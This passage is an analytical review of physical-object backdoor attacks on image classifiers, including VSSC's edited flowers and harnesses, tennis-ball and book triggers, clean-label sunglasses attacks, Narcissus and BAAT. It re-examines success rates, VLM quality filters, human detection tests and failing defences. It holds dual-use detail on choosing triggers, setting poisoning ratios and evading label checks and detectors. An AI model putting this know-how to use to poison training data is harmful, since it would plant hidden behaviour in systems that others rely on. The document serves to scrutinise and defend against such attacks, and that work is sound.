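Wang and colleagues filter out such failures with the same kind of VLM check that produces the insertion success rate (ISR). The VLM answers yes-or-no questions about the object's presence and fit, and a picture passes only if every answer is "yes". If an edited picture fails, the software edits the original again. It drops the picture after three failed attempts.

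Yang and colleagues rank all the candidate pictures with ImageReward and keep as many of the best as they need. ImageReward is a model trained on people's judgements of generated pictures, and it estimates how much people would like a picture as an illustration of a given description. Yang and colleagues rejected the usual measures of image generators because those compare whole collections of pictures and can't show which individual ones are bad.

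A yes-or-no check can leave an attacker with too few poisoned pictures, while a ranking can let in pictures without the object. Suppose the attacker needs 100 poisoned pictures and has 150 candidates, of which only 60 contain the object. An accurate yes-or-no check keeps 60, so the poisoning ratio falls below its target. Keeping the 100 top-ranked candidates includes at least 40 without the object. A single score can also let one quality make up for another, so an attractive picture of a dog with no tennis ball might outrank an ugly one that has the ball.

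Wang and colleagues compared the ASR with and without their check. The check raised the digital ASR for every dataset, trigger and network they tried, by up to 10.11 percentage points with ResNet-18. They didn't make the same comparison with real objects, so it isn't clear how much the check would help a physical attacker.

Wang and colleagues probably also left out test pictures that never passed the check, 102 for the red flower and 50 for the harness. This is likely because the dog dataset has 700 test pictures outside the target class, and the other attacks' success rates are multiples of 1/700, whereas the red flower's are multiples of 1/598 and the harness's are multiples of 1/650.

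Leaving failed edits out of the test makes sense if the aim is to measure how the classifier responds to a well-drawn flower. But it overstates the success rate for an attacker who has to edit a particular picture, because the software would fail on about 15% of them. Counting those failures would lower the flower's digital ASR from 95.7% to 81.7%. A physical attacker with a real flower wouldn't have this problem. If the comparison without the check also included failed test pictures, part of the 10-point gain came from easier test pictures rather than a stronger backdoor.

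### How many pictures pass?

Wang and colleagues start with 1.5 times as many pictures as they need, to allow for failures. Let *r* be the intended poisoning ratio and *q* the probability that one attempt passes the check. If attempts are independent, all three fail with probability (1 − *q*)³, so the final poisoning ratio is

1.5 × *r* × (1 − (1 − *q*)³), up to a maximum of *r*.

The ISR estimates *q*. The table shows the formula's results for some of the objects proposed for the food pictures, with an intended ratio of 10%.

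| Object | ISR (*q*) | Pictures that pass within three attempts | Final poisoning ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cubes | 0.05 | 14% | 2.1% |
| Napkin | 0.14 | 36% | 5.5% |
| Bowl | 0.24 | 56% | 8.4% |
| Leaf | 0.29 | 64% | 9.6% |
| Candle | 0.33 | 70% | 10% |
| Nuts | 0.86 | 99.7% | 10% |

Wang and colleagues tested the bowl as an example of a poor trigger and report a final ratio of 8.34%, close to the predicted 8.4%. The match is partly luck, because if the ISR comes from only 21 trials, as the rounding suggests, the true value of *q* could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.11 to 0.45, which gives a final ratio between 4% and 10%.

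The attempts may not be independent either. Some pictures have nowhere to put a bowl, so every attempt on them fails. In the extreme case where half the pictures always pass and the rest never do, the ISR would be 0.5, but three attempts would get only 50% of the pictures through instead of the 87.5% the formula predicts.

By the formula, an object needs an ISR of only about 0.31 to reach the intended ratio, so Wang and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 is stricter than necessary if the only aim is to get enough pictures. Red pepper and candle fell below the threshold but could still have supplied enough pictures.

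The other poor trigger, a food bag added to the dog pictures, did far worse. Its final ratio was 0.91%, or roughly 180 poisoned pictures out of 19,500 instead of the planned 1,950. The formula implies that only about one attempt in 50 passed.

The shortage of poisoned pictures is a reasonable explanation for the food bag's low ASR but not for the bowl's, because nuts reached a digital ASR of 93.9% at a poisoning ratio of 5%, and the bowl's ratio was 8.34%. The bowl's pictures were more likely the problem. Many ordinary food pictures may already contain bowls and have correct labels, which would weaken the link between bowls and the target class. The check may also have accepted bad edits.

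### When the check makes mistakes

An automatic check is least reliable for objects with a low ISR, which need it most. As an illustration, suppose a VLM accepts 95% of good edits and 10% of bad ones. The table shows what these rates would imply for objects with different ISRs.

| Object | Attempts accepted (ISR) | Edits that are really good | Bad edits among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuts | 86% | 89% | 1% |
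| Bowl | 24% | 16% | 35% |

The check is equally accurate in both rows. The bowl does worse because the editor fails so often, which gives the VLM many more bad pictures to accept by mistake. Repeated attempts make this worse, because a picture to which the editor can never add a bowl still has a 27% chance of being accepted within three attempts. For the food bag, wrongly accepting just 2% of bad edits would account for nearly all the accepted pictures.

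Better editors would reduce these errors even if the VLM stayed the same. This supports Wang and colleagues' view that the check will matter less as editing improves.

Neither they nor Yang and colleagues appear to have measured how often their check agrees with human judgments, so its real error rate is unknown. Several 2026 studies tested newer VLMs on related tasks, with mixed results.

The least encouraging evidence comes from Luo and colleagues, who tested nine VLMs on 452 photographs edited to remove an essential part of an object, such as a bicycle's handlebar. The models detected the missing part in only 40% to 70% of the photographs, although they were at least 94% accurate when the part was present. People noticed it was missing 98% of the time, partly because the researchers redid any edit that most annotators got wrong.

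A missing handlebar is harder for a VLM to detect than a missing flower, because bicycles usually have handlebars but dogs aren't usually pictured with flowers. The result is more worrying for triggers chosen because they belong in the scene. For example, a VLM that associates dogs with harnesses may report a harness that the editor never added.

Asking a second VLM may not help much. All nine models missed the same 73 pictures. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Even when given a made-up object detector report that correctly listed the part as missing, each model still made between 44% and 85% of its original errors.

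An image generator and a VLM could share blind spots because both learn from large collections of captioned pictures. If neither has learned how a flower's stem should bend under its own weight, the generator can draw it wrongly and the VLM can approve it. For VSSC, Wang and colleagues also used GPT-4 both to propose the objects and to judge whether they suited the pictures. The risk of shared blind spots is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured it for trigger objects.

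VLM ratings can also depend on details unrelated to the edit. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, tested five VLM judges on 1,196 edited pictures. Adding a small sticker away from the edit or telling the judge that most people liked the result shifted the ratings, though neither changed the quality of the edit. When one model compared two edits, swapping their order reversed 60.9% of its choices, while repeating the question reversed 10.5%. VSSC checks one picture at a time, so the order problem doesn't apply, but an irrelevant detail could still change the result for a borderline picture.

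*VETO (2026)*, a study of ways to protect pictures from AI editing, has the closest test of a yes-or-no check. Five people judged whether each of 300 edits had succeeded, and pairs of them agreed 82.1% of the time on average. Google's Gemini agreed with the majority on 87.0% of the pictures, and Alibaba's Qwen on 71.9%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.60 for Gemini and 0.37 for Qwen. A good VLM can therefore be a useful filter, but the choice of model matters a lot.

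In *GRADE (2026)*, automatic scores for edited pictures were also fairly close to expert ratings. They differed from the average ratings of five experts by about 10% of the scale, although the comparison covered only 68 samples. With two other VLMs as judges, the difference was 8% to 18%, depending on which quality they rated.

Agreement among VLMs is weaker evidence than agreement with people. *Whose Values Are Generated? (2026)* used three VLM judges to study the cultural values shown in generated pictures. The kappa among the judges was 0.55, but against the human majority the best judge reached only 0.30 and the other two were below 0.15. The task was hard for people too, with a kappa of 0.30 among themselves. On the simpler question of whether a value was present at all, an automatic score reached 0.65 against human reviewers.

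By that pattern, a VLM should be better at confirming that a flower is in the picture than at judging whether it looks natural. Researchers could check this by asking people to judge a random sample of accepted and rejected pictures without seeing the VLM's answers. The rejected pictures matter because throwing out good but unusual flowers would make the training data less varied.

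## How often does the real object work after training on synthetic images?

When Wang and colleagues altered 5% of the training images, real objects activated the VSSC backdoor 60% to 65% of the time, compared with 90% to 96% for generated objects in the digital test. The table shows the results for all four triggers on ResNet-18, taken from the study's 2024 revision.

| Trigger | Training pictures | Digital ASR | Real-object ASR | Gap |
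|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red flower | Dogs | 95.65% | 65% | 31 points |
| Harness | Dogs | 89.69% | 61% | 29 points |
| Nuts | Food | 93.91% | 60% | 34 points |
| Strawberry | Food | 91.15% | 62% | 29 points |

A backdoor that works 60% of the time is still serious, because a normal classifier would rarely mistake another breed for a Maltese. An attacker may also be able to move the flower and try again. If each attempt had a 65% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of two would succeed about 88% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a network that misses the flower beside a particular dog may well miss it again.

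### Why a real flower is harder than a printed one

In the recapture test with the same network and poisoning ratio, the flower trigger had an ASR of 97.62%. Printing and photographing the pictures therefore weakened the attack only slightly, and almost all of the gap comes from replacing the printed flower with a real one.

A print shows the same flower that the software drew, in the same place and at the same size relative to the dog. The camera may blur it or change its colour, but the network still receives a picture much like the ones in the digital test. A real flower can be a different variety, face away from the camera or be half hidden behind a paw. The dog and the setting are also new, so the real-object test changes the rest of the picture as well as the trigger.

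A print is also flat, so tilting it distorts the dog and the flower together and doesn't reveal another side of the flower, as walking around a real one would. In *DiffPhysBA*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) criticise an earlier diffusion-based attack because its physical test used only rephotographed prints, which can't reproduce the changes of view in a three-dimensional scene.

Researchers could separate the causes of the gap by placing real flowers in front of printed dog pictures from the original test set. If the ASR stayed near 98%, the new dogs and settings would explain most of the gap. If it fell to about 65%, most of the gap would be due to the difference between generated and real flowers.

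### What a higher success rate costs the attacker

The real flower worked as a trigger more often when the attacker altered more of the 19,500 dog pictures in the training set. The last column assumes that the 15 breeds started with 1,300 pictures each and that all the altered pictures came from other breeds.

| Poisoning ratio | Altered pictures | Real-flower ASR (95% interval) | Share of "Maltese" training pictures that are altered |
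|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 975 | 65% (55% to 74%) | 43% |
| 10% | 1,950 | 79% (70% to 86%) | 60% |
| 20% | 3,900 | 83% (74% to 89%) | 75% |
| 30% | 5,850 | 89% (81% to 94%) | 82% |

Doubling the altered pictures from 975 to 1,950 raised the ASR by 14 points. The next 3,900 raised it by only 10.

A higher poisoning rate also raises the risk of discovery. At 30% poisoning, the training set would have 7,150 pictures labelled "Maltese" and an average of about 880 for each other breed. A developer could notice this just by counting the labels. Even at 5%, "Maltese" would have nearly twice as many pictures as the average breed.

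The network already recognised generated flowers at 5% poisoning, so it is less obvious why more of them improved its response to real ones. The extra pictures probably showed it more kinds of flower. They also gave the flower more weight in training, which could have strengthened the backdoor without added variety. Comparing training on 5,850 different altered pictures with training on 975 repeated six times would show whether variety or weight matters more.

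### How much can 100 photographs show?

Wang and colleagues used 100 real photographs for each trigger. That is enough to establish a gap for the red flower (95% interval about 55% to 74%), but not to rank the four triggers, because their real-object rates differ by at most five points.

The interval is calculated as if the photographs were independent, but several may show the same dog or flower. Suppose there were 20 dogs with five photographs each, and results for the same dog had a correlation of 0.5. The 100 photographs would give about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 48% to 79%.

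More than 70% of the photographs came from an iPhone 12 and the rest from social media. The social media pictures add other cameras and scenes that the researchers didn't arrange, but a combined success rate can hide a large difference between the two groups. For example, 65 successes among 70 phone photographs and 30 social media pictures could mean about 65% in each group, or 56 of the 70 (80%) and 9 of the 30 (30%). The second result would suggest that the backdoor works mainly when someone sets up the photograph carefully.

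A bigger weakness is that the classifier's real-object test included no rival attacks, such as a printed BadNets patch placed beside the same dogs. The comparison of image editors also used real objects, and pasted triggers did worst, but it only compared ways of making a VSSC trigger. The 65% result therefore shows that a real flower can activate the backdoor, but not whether it works better than a simpler physical trigger.

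### Tennis balls and books in real photographs

Yang and colleagues had a larger and more varied set of photographs. They used seven models of phone and a compact camera to photograph dogs, cats, bags, bottles and chairs, with a tennis ball in 606 of the pictures and books in 292. (Their table gives a total of 238 for the books, but its five classes add up to 292.)

ResNet-18 was trained on the same five ImageNet classes, with "dog" as the target class. The clean training set had 18,741 pictures, so 5% poisoning is about 940 pictures.

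The reported success rates on real photographs seem to include photographs of dogs, which don't belong in the test because "dog" is the right answer for them. Only 442 of the tennis-ball photographs and 247 of the book photographs show something other than a dog. But all the reported tennis-ball rates match whole numbers of successes out of 601, and all but one of the book rates match whole numbers out of 287. Each total is five less than the number of photographs in the full collection, including those of dogs.

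The last column of the table therefore gives the ASR without the dogs, calculated as if the network had labelled every dog correctly. This is approximately the lowest ASR consistent with the published figures.

| Training pictures | Poisoning ratio | Digital ASR | Reported real-photo ASR | Lowest ASR without dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis ball, edited | 5% | 76.8% | 80.5% | 73% |
| Tennis ball, edited | 10% | 80.2% | 81.7% | 75% |
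| Book, edited | 5% | 75.6% | 66.5% | 60% |
| Book, edited | 10% | 77.0% | 71.1% | 66% |
| Tennis ball, generated | 10% | 88.0% | 91.5% | 88% |
| Tennis ball, generated | 20% | 90.4% | 94.8% | 93% |
| Tennis ball, generated | 30% | 88.2% | 92.4% | 90% |
| Tennis ball, generated | 40% | 89.3% | 91.7% | 89% |
| Tennis ball, generated | 50% | 88.6% | 86.4% | 81% |
| Book, generated | 10% | 96.9% | 57.8% | 50% |
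| Book, generated | 20% | 97.8% | 74.2% | 70% |
| Book, generated | 30% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 81% |
| Book, generated | 40% | 98.3% | 83.3% | 80% |
| Book, generated | 50% | 98.5% | 74.9% | 70% |

Yang and colleagues say that generated pictures gave a higher ASR than edited ones, both digitally and on real photographs, mainly because the generated objects were larger. That holds for the tennis ball. For the book at 10% poisoning, generated pictures did much better than edited ones in the digital test (97% against 77%) but worse on real photographs (58% against 71%), so an attacker who relied on the digital test would have chosen the less effective method.

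The 58% may not be evidence of a working backdoor. The same network misclassified 39% of the real photographs without a trigger, or about 127 pictures. If it had labelled all of those "dog", it would have given that label to about 52% of the trigger-free pictures of other things, roughly the same as the 50% in the last column. Its errors were probably spread more evenly across the classes, but the published figures don't rule out this possibility.

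The same check supports the results for networks trained on edited pictures. At 10% poisoning, they labelled at most about 29% of ordinary non-dog pictures "dog", well below the 66% for books and 75% for tennis balls. Heat maps of real photographs also highlighted the book or the ball, though Yang and colleagues show only a few examples.

Poisoning more of the training data didn't always raise the attack success rate (ASR). With generated books, the ASR rose until 30% poisoning and fell at 50%, and with generated tennis balls it changed little before falling at 50%. The steady rise with VSSC's red flower may therefore not hold for every object or image-generation method.

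### Do the two studies agree?

The two studies found broadly similar success rates for real objects after training on edited pictures. At 10% poisoning, the ASR was 79% for the red flower in Wang and colleagues' study. In Yang and colleagues' study, it was at least 75% for the tennis ball and 66% for the book.

The digital test overstated the real object's success by 29 to 34 points for VSSC at 5% poisoning, but by at most about 15 points for the edited book and 5 for the edited tennis ball.

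Part of the disagreement probably comes from the digital tests. Wang and colleagues seem to have left out test pictures in which the editor failed to add a convincing object. Counting those failures would reduce the flower's gap from 31 points to about 17. If Yang and colleagues kept such pictures, their digital ASR would be lower and their gap would look smaller. The objects also differ, and tennis balls look much more alike than flowers do.

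Neither study trained a matching network on real photographs of its trigger, so the results don't show that synthetic images caused the whole gap. Training on real photographs doesn't guarantee a high ASR either. In Dao and colleagues' cat study, a tennis ball reached only 73% even after they retrained the whole network. However, they needed only 27 poisoned photographs, while Yang and colleagues used about 940 edited ones for a similar result. The comparison is rough because the backdoor in the cat study had to work only on cats. A fair test would be to train one network on real photographs of an object and another on the same number of edited ones, then test both on new scenes.

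Both studies of synthetic triggers also relied on wrong labels. Dao and colleagues tried to plant a tennis-ball backdoor with correct labels by hiding faint noise in pictures of the target animal. Even in the setting with the most noise and the largest number of altered pictures, a real tennis ball beside a cat triggered the backdoor only 10% to 36% of the time, depending on the target. Sunglasses worked at least 97% of the time in the equivalent face test.

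### Vision transformers and other newer networks

ResNet-18 and VGG19-BN are convolutional networks, which process an image by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and calculate how much information each patch should take from the others. A transformer might therefore respond differently to an object away from the main subject.

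Sun and colleagues tested one transformer, Swin, with a real object. Their systems search for other pictures of the same person rather than sorting pictures into classes. The backdoor makes the search match a chosen target to anyone carrying a particular bag. They used a diffusion model to add the bag to training pictures from two public collections, then tested the networks on generated and real bags.

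| Network | Market-1501: generated | Market-1501: real | MSMT17: generated | MSMT17: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin (transformer) | 96.38% | 94.40% | 88.58% | 85.58% |
| ConvNeXt | 96.76% | 91.79% | 88.53% | 84.90% |
| AGW | 95.69% | 82.30% | 94.07% | 89.18% |
| BoT | 96.50% | 84.12% | 94.12% | 69.40% |
| PCB | 95.78% | 69.40% | 87.21% | 82.26% |
| HRNet-18 | 96.35% | 82.46% | 89.05% | 81.72% |

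Swin had the smallest gap on both collections, at 2 and 3 points, so a transformer doesn't necessarily resist a real trigger. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, had the second smallest on both, which suggests that the small gaps may have more to do with newer designs or better initial training than with transformers. PCB and BoT each had a gap of about 25 points on one collection and a much smaller one on the other, so results from a single dataset can be misleading.

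The bag was also an easier test than VSSC's flowers. Sun and colleagues gave the image generator a reference picture of the bag to reproduce one particular design, and used a person-matching network to make the generated bags look more like real ones in surveillance pictures. They report a real-object ASR 25.6% higher than with pasted bags. An attacker can apparently close much of the gap by making the training object look more like the one they will carry, but the backdoor may then depend on that object.

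No later study appears to have repeated either the VSSC or the tennis-ball experiment with a vision transformer that classifies ordinary pictures. Among more recent transformer studies, *PASTA* (2026) uses digital patches that still work when moved to neighbouring parts of the picture, and *DETOUR* (2026) uses a real mug photographed from several viewpoints but attacks object detectors. *FIGhost* describes research on physical backdoors in VLMs as limited.

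## Can people spot the poisoned images?

A person checking for a backdoor could notice that software has altered a picture, that a picture has the wrong label, or that an odd object is in the scene when the attacker uses the trigger. An attack can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, a picture with a perfectly drawn harness can still have the wrong label, and a person could notice a paper chessboard stuck to someone's face even if the label is correct.

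### Does the picture look altered?

Researchers often describe a trigger as stealthy without testing whether people can see it. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) recreated 20 attacks, half of them backdoors, and collected more than 30,000 judgements of the resulting images. Most of the attacks left changes that people could see.

Wang and colleagues tested their VSSC trigger on people. They used software to add harnesses to ten dog pictures, then mixed these with ten natural pictures of dogs in harnesses. For each of the other attacks, they mixed ten altered pictures with ten ordinary ones. Forty participants learned how the attacks worked and then judged whether each picture was altered, which gave 800 answers per attack. The fooling rate is the share of answers that were wrong.

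| Attack | Altered pictures judged natural | Natural pictures judged altered | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSSC (harness) | 58.5% | 44.0% | 51.3% |
| WaNet | 42.3% | 28.5% | 35.4% |
| SSBA | 33.8% | 34.8% | 34.3% |
| BppAttack | 13.8% | 29.0% | 21.4% |
| Blended | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.9% |

An average of 50% means guessing, because half of the pictures were altered. Suppose someone ignores the pictures and answers "altered" with probability *p*. That person gets a share 1 − *p* of the altered pictures wrong and a share *p* of the natural ones, so the average is

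((1 − *p*) + *p*)/2 = 1/2,

whatever *p* is. The rate for altered pictures can mislead on its own, because someone who calls everything natural gets all of them wrong without even looking.

Participants judged 41.5% of VSSC's edited harnesses and 44% of the real ones to be altered, so they couldn't tell the two apart. They almost always recognised the faint cartoon that Blended adds.

The exact rates depend on the pictures and the participants. In Nguyen and Tran's earlier inspection test, whose approach Wang and colleagues followed, the average fooling rate was 28.0% for WaNet and 5.7% for Blended.

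### What the harness test leaves open

Wang and colleagues tested only the harness, not the red flower, which is more likely to look out of place.

The VSSC test also used different comparison pictures. All 20 of its pictures contained a harness, so participants had to judge whether the harness looked real, whereas with Blended they only had to look for a cartoon. If the natural VSSC pictures had shown dogs without harnesses, anyone who knew the trigger could have found every altered picture.

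Wang and colleagues' choice is reasonable, since an inspector wouldn't normally know the trigger or have the original picture to compare. But the 51.3% for VSSC and the 35.4% for WaNet therefore measure different things, and the gap between them doesn't prove that VSSC is harder to notice.

The 800 answers also cover only ten edited harnesses, and some edits are easier to spot than others, so the answers are less informative than their number suggests. If the fooling rates of individual edits had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average for ten new edits could easily be 12 points higher or lower.

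Quality filtering probably helped too, since Wang and colleagues use only pictures that pass their automatic check. Such a filter can make a large difference. In *SAGI* (2025), 42 people looked for edits in AI-edited pictures that an automatic method had sorted by how deceptive they were. They recognised 74% of the least deceptive pictures as edited, but only 35% of the most deceptive. The harness result may therefore not apply to objects that software draws less well.

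People can often do better than chance at spotting AI edits in general. Nebioglu and colleagues asked 153 people to judge 20 pictures each, with no time limit. They correctly identified 71.6% of the real pictures and 63.8% of the edited ones, an average error rate of about 32%.

### Is the label wrong?

Wang and colleagues asked participants whether a picture was altered but did not ask whether its label was correct, so they did not test the most obvious weakness of their attack, which is that the labels are wrong. If an attacker adds a harness to a picture of a beagle and labels it "Maltese", anyone who can tell the two breeds apart can see the mistake, even if they don't notice the harness.

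Wrong labels can also give away poisoned pictures with faint triggers. *BAAT*, a 2022 workshop paper, pointed out that users can find sample-specific attacks by comparing pictures with their labels. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) likewise describes mislabelled pictures as detectable even when the trigger is hard to see.

A small random check is often enough. If *r* is the poisoning ratio, the chance that a sample of *n* pictures contains at least one poisoned one is

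1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

This reaches 95% when *n* is about 3/*r*. At VSSC's lowest ratio of 5%, a developer would need to check only about 60 of the 19,500 pictures.

One wrong label doesn't prove an attack, because ordinary datasets contain mistakes. But a developer who noticed one and then looked through the pictures labelled "Maltese" would find that about 43% showed another breed, most of them next to the same kind of object. People are much more likely to notice this pattern than a flaw in a single picture.

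In the sunglasses attack by Dao and colleagues, only 0.29% of the training photographs had wrong labels, so a developer would have to check about 1,000 photographs for a 95% chance of seeing one. The developer would also need to recognise the people in them. Wrong labels could also go unnoticed in a dataset of medical scans or rare insects, where few people can judge the labels.

### Correct labels with an optimised patch

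Clean-label poisoning avoids wrong labels, but the trigger has to compete with the target class's own features. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *NARCISSUS* with the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10. When 25 of the 50,000 pictures were poisoned, the ASR was 88% with wrong labels but 3% with correct ones. Correctly labelled attacks with ordinary triggers passed 90% ASR only when about 70% of the target class was poisoned. At that level, accuracy on clean pictures of the target class fell from 94% to about 85%, while every other class stayed above 89%, a difference that a developer might notice when comparing classes.

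Narcissus replaces the arbitrary patch with a pattern that is strong evidence for the target class. The attacker trains a substitute network on similar public pictures and examples of the target class, then adjusts the pattern to make that network as confident as possible in the target class. The pattern therefore reinforces the features that the real network learns instead of competing with them.

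In digital tests, Narcissus reached an ASR of 97% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet with 0.05% of the training images poisoned. On a dataset of public figures' faces, altering three photographs produced an ASR of almost 100%. *Checkerboard* has since shown that an attack using correctly labelled images doesn't always need a substitute network, although moderate blurring almost disables its faint pattern.

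The evidence for a physical version of Narcissus is much weaker. Zeng and colleagues designed a small square patch to tolerate changes in position, rotation and colour, and added it to 50 pictures of bullfrogs. They then displayed the patch on a phone screen in front of a camera. It activated the backdoor, while a white square and a patch of random noise did not. They report this as a video demonstration without a success rate, so it isn't clear how robust the patch is.

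The physical version is also much less stealthy. Dao and colleagues describe the patch as conspicuous, and the attacker has to put it in the training pictures as well as the scene. The labels are correct, but an inspector may find it suspicious that so many bullfrogs have a coloured square next to them.

### Correct labels with an edited attribute

In *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) tried the same approach with triggers that vary from picture to picture. They altered 80% of the target-class images in a 100-class subset of ImageNet and left the labels correct. WaNet's ASR was at most 2% and SSBA's was 0.9%. Strengthening WaNet's warp raised its ASR to 60% but visibly distorted the pictures. Making SSBA's noise eight times stronger barely helped.

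Zhu and colleagues argue that these triggers have to be faint because they are unrelated to the picture's content, so people see a strong version as damage. Their own attack, also called BAAT, changes an attribute that people accept as part of the picture. On faces, software gives the target person a tall purple hairstyle, and on ordinary photographs, it applies the style of an oil painting. Both changes are large enough for the network to learn.

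| Pictures | ASR, VGG-16 | ASR, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces (20 people, purple hair) | 78% | 81% |
| ImageNet subset (100 classes, painting style) | 66% | 59% |

These rates are high for correctly labelled pictures. Clean accuracy hardly changed on faces and rose slightly on the ImageNet subset. But the attack again altered 80% of the target class. Zhu et al. assume that whoever inspects the faces knows nothing about the target person. Someone who works with that person would probably question why they have purple hair in most of the photographs.

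BAAT's tests also don't show whether the attack works in the physical world, because software edited the test pictures too. A person could wear a purple wig, but nobody appears to have measured whether that would work. A painting style has no obvious physical equivalent.

### Correct labels with a real object

Dao and colleagues tried to plant an object trigger by adding correctly labelled photographs of the target person wearing sunglasses, but the attack success rate was 0%. In their 2024 paper, it was also 0% for four of five pairs of people. The fifth pair reached 82%, probably because some of the target person's ordinary photographs already showed similar eyeglasses.

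Their alternative leaves the object out of the training pictures. The attacker starts with photographs of one person or animal (the source class) with the real object. The attacker then computes small changes to correctly labelled pictures of the target class, so that training on them affects the network much as training on mislabelled photographs of the object would. If this works, the network learns to link the object with the target class.

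Dao and colleagues compared three ways to do this. The first imitates the effect of the mislabelled photographs on the network's weights, the second imitates their effect on the direction in which training adjusts those weights, and the third imitates their effect on the network's internal features. The second method worked best overall. The table gives its results on photographs of real objects, with 10% of the target-class pictures altered.

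| Real object | Altered pictures | ASR, final layer retrained | ASR, whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 30 | 95.2% | 99.1% |
| Fake beard | 26 | 99.3% | 100% |
| Tennis ball | 27 | 95.1% | 75.3% |
| Phone | 30 | 87.1% | 61.5% |

The choice of method matters most for the harder objects. When Dao and colleagues retrained the whole network, imitating the weights instead gave an attack success rate of only 27% for the tennis ball and 2% for the phone.

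With the ball and the phone, the best method did 2 to 9 points better than mislabelling real photographs. Dao and colleagues attribute this to the network generalising instead of memorising. However, their method had more information, because it used half of the several hundred photographs of each object to calculate the changes, while the mislabelling attack used only about 30.

The test also included the photographs used to create the changes. If the attack had worked on every one of those, an overall ASR of 75% for the tennis ball would mean only about 51% on the rest. The gap is unlikely to be that large, but testing only on new photographs would give a better estimate.

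### How visible are the small changes?

Dao and colleagues limited how many brightness levels each pixel could change by. The next table shows the trade-off for the tennis ball when they retrained the whole network. These rates come from a separate experiment, so they don't exactly match those above.

| Target-class pictures altered | Limit of 4 levels | Limit of 16 levels | Limit of 48 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
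| 2.5% | 12% | 17% | 37% |
| 10% | 55% | 65% | 78% |
| 30% | 82% | 93% | 87% |

An attacker who can alter more pictures can therefore make each change much fainter. Very strong changes can weaken the attack, perhaps because the noise makes the trigger's features harder to learn.

The main results used a limit of 16 levels and a method that Dao and colleagues say often leaves noticeable noise on faces. The near-perfect rates for sunglasses and beards may therefore come from pictures that a careful inspector could spot. A smoother version kept the ASR at 74% for the tennis ball and 66% for the phone, so making the changes harder to see doesn't have to lower the ASR much. In their 2024 paper, a similar change cut the typical pixel difference on faces by more than half.

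Neither paper appears to have tested the altered images on people. Pixel measurements can't fully replace such tests, since Liu and colleagues found a significant gap between those measurements and what people notice.

The faint changes could also make the attack less robust during training. A real tennis ball still works as a trigger when the test image is blurred or compressed, but the noise used to train the network to respond to it has to survive any processing the developer applies to the training images. Li, Chen and Chen found that compressing images before training badly weakened two other clean-label attacks. Dao and colleagues' attack might hold up better, but it needs to be tested the same way.

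### What the attacker has to know

Dao and colleagues assume that the developer starts with a pretrained network and that the attacker knows its architecture (the design of its layers). The attack depends on knowing the architecture. When the attacker prepared the pictures on one architecture and the developer trained another, the tennis ball's ASR was between 0% and 2.4%.

Preparing the pictures on four architectures at once raised the ASR to between 87% and 94% on three of them. It reached only 37% on the fourth, a small vision transformer called DeiT-tiny. The result shows that an attacker can prepare for several architectures the developer is likely to choose. It doesn't show that the attack works on other architectures, because the developer's was always one of the four.

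The backdoor is also designed for one source class. In Dao and colleagues' example, an employee puts on particular sunglasses so that a face recognition system identifies him as the chief executive. This restriction helps limit accidental activation by other people, but it is a narrower goal than VSSC's, so the two attacks' success rates aren't directly comparable.

### Does the object look odd in the scene?

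Someone standing near the camera sees only a real object, not the training images or their labels. There are no editing flaws to give the attack away, but an unusual object still might. A harness on a dog or a tennis ball beside a cat looks normal, whereas a phone showing a strange coloured square probably looks suspicious. Even ordinary sunglasses can look odd at a door camera at night.

People generally have less chance to check test pictures than training pictures, which a developer can spend a week looking through. Zeng and colleagues point out that test pictures often arrive one at a time and need an immediate answer, as in a self-driving car.

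Participants in the VSSC inspection study judged software-edited pictures instead of scenes with real objects, so the study doesn't measure whether a guard or passer-by would notice the trigger. No study of these attacks appears to have tested this.

*Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026) offers a useful design for such a test. In the study, 59 people viewed 60 scenes, which were either unedited or had a small or large edit that was plausible or implausible. The researchers replaced badly drawn edits so that differences between the plausible and implausible versions would reflect how well the change suited the scene. They also tracked where participants looked, which can help distinguish people who never saw the change from those who saw it but didn't find it odd. To test real triggers, researchers could film the same flower beside a dog and on a speedboat, then ask viewers whether anything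 seemed wrong.

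## Which defences work against object triggers?

A developer can look for a backdoor in the training images, change how the network trains, inspect or repair the finished network, or screen the images it receives in use. Researchers designed most defences for digital triggers. Many rely on the trigger being small or looking the same in every image, but an object such as a red flower or a bandana is larger and its appearance varies between photos.

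Some defences weaken object triggers a lot. In the best result on a harness trigger, the defence cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 90% to 1% but more than doubled the network's error rate on ordinary pictures. Methods that only try to detect the backdoor have done much worse.

Wenger and colleagues tested four well-known detection methods on their face recognition networks, which were trained with 25% of the images poisoned. The table shows the share of backdoored networks that Neural Cleanse flagged and the share of poisoned or trigger images that each of the other three methods caught.

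| Trigger | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | Neural Cleanse | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 44% | 43% | 60% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 41% | 47% | 10% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 43% | 54% | 0% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 44% | 48% | 0% | 21% |
| White tape | 41% | 41% | 30% | 39% |
| Bandana | 45% | 42% | 0% | 39% |

Wenger and colleagues conclude that all four methods fail. The causes differ, and some have little to do with the trigger being a real object.

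### Before training: looking for unusual images

Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering search the training set for poisoned images. The developer trains a network on the suspect data and records how strongly each image activates the network's internal neurons. Activation Clustering sorts the images of each class into groups with similar activations. Spectral Signatures finds the direction in which a class's activations vary most and removes the images that lie furthest along it.

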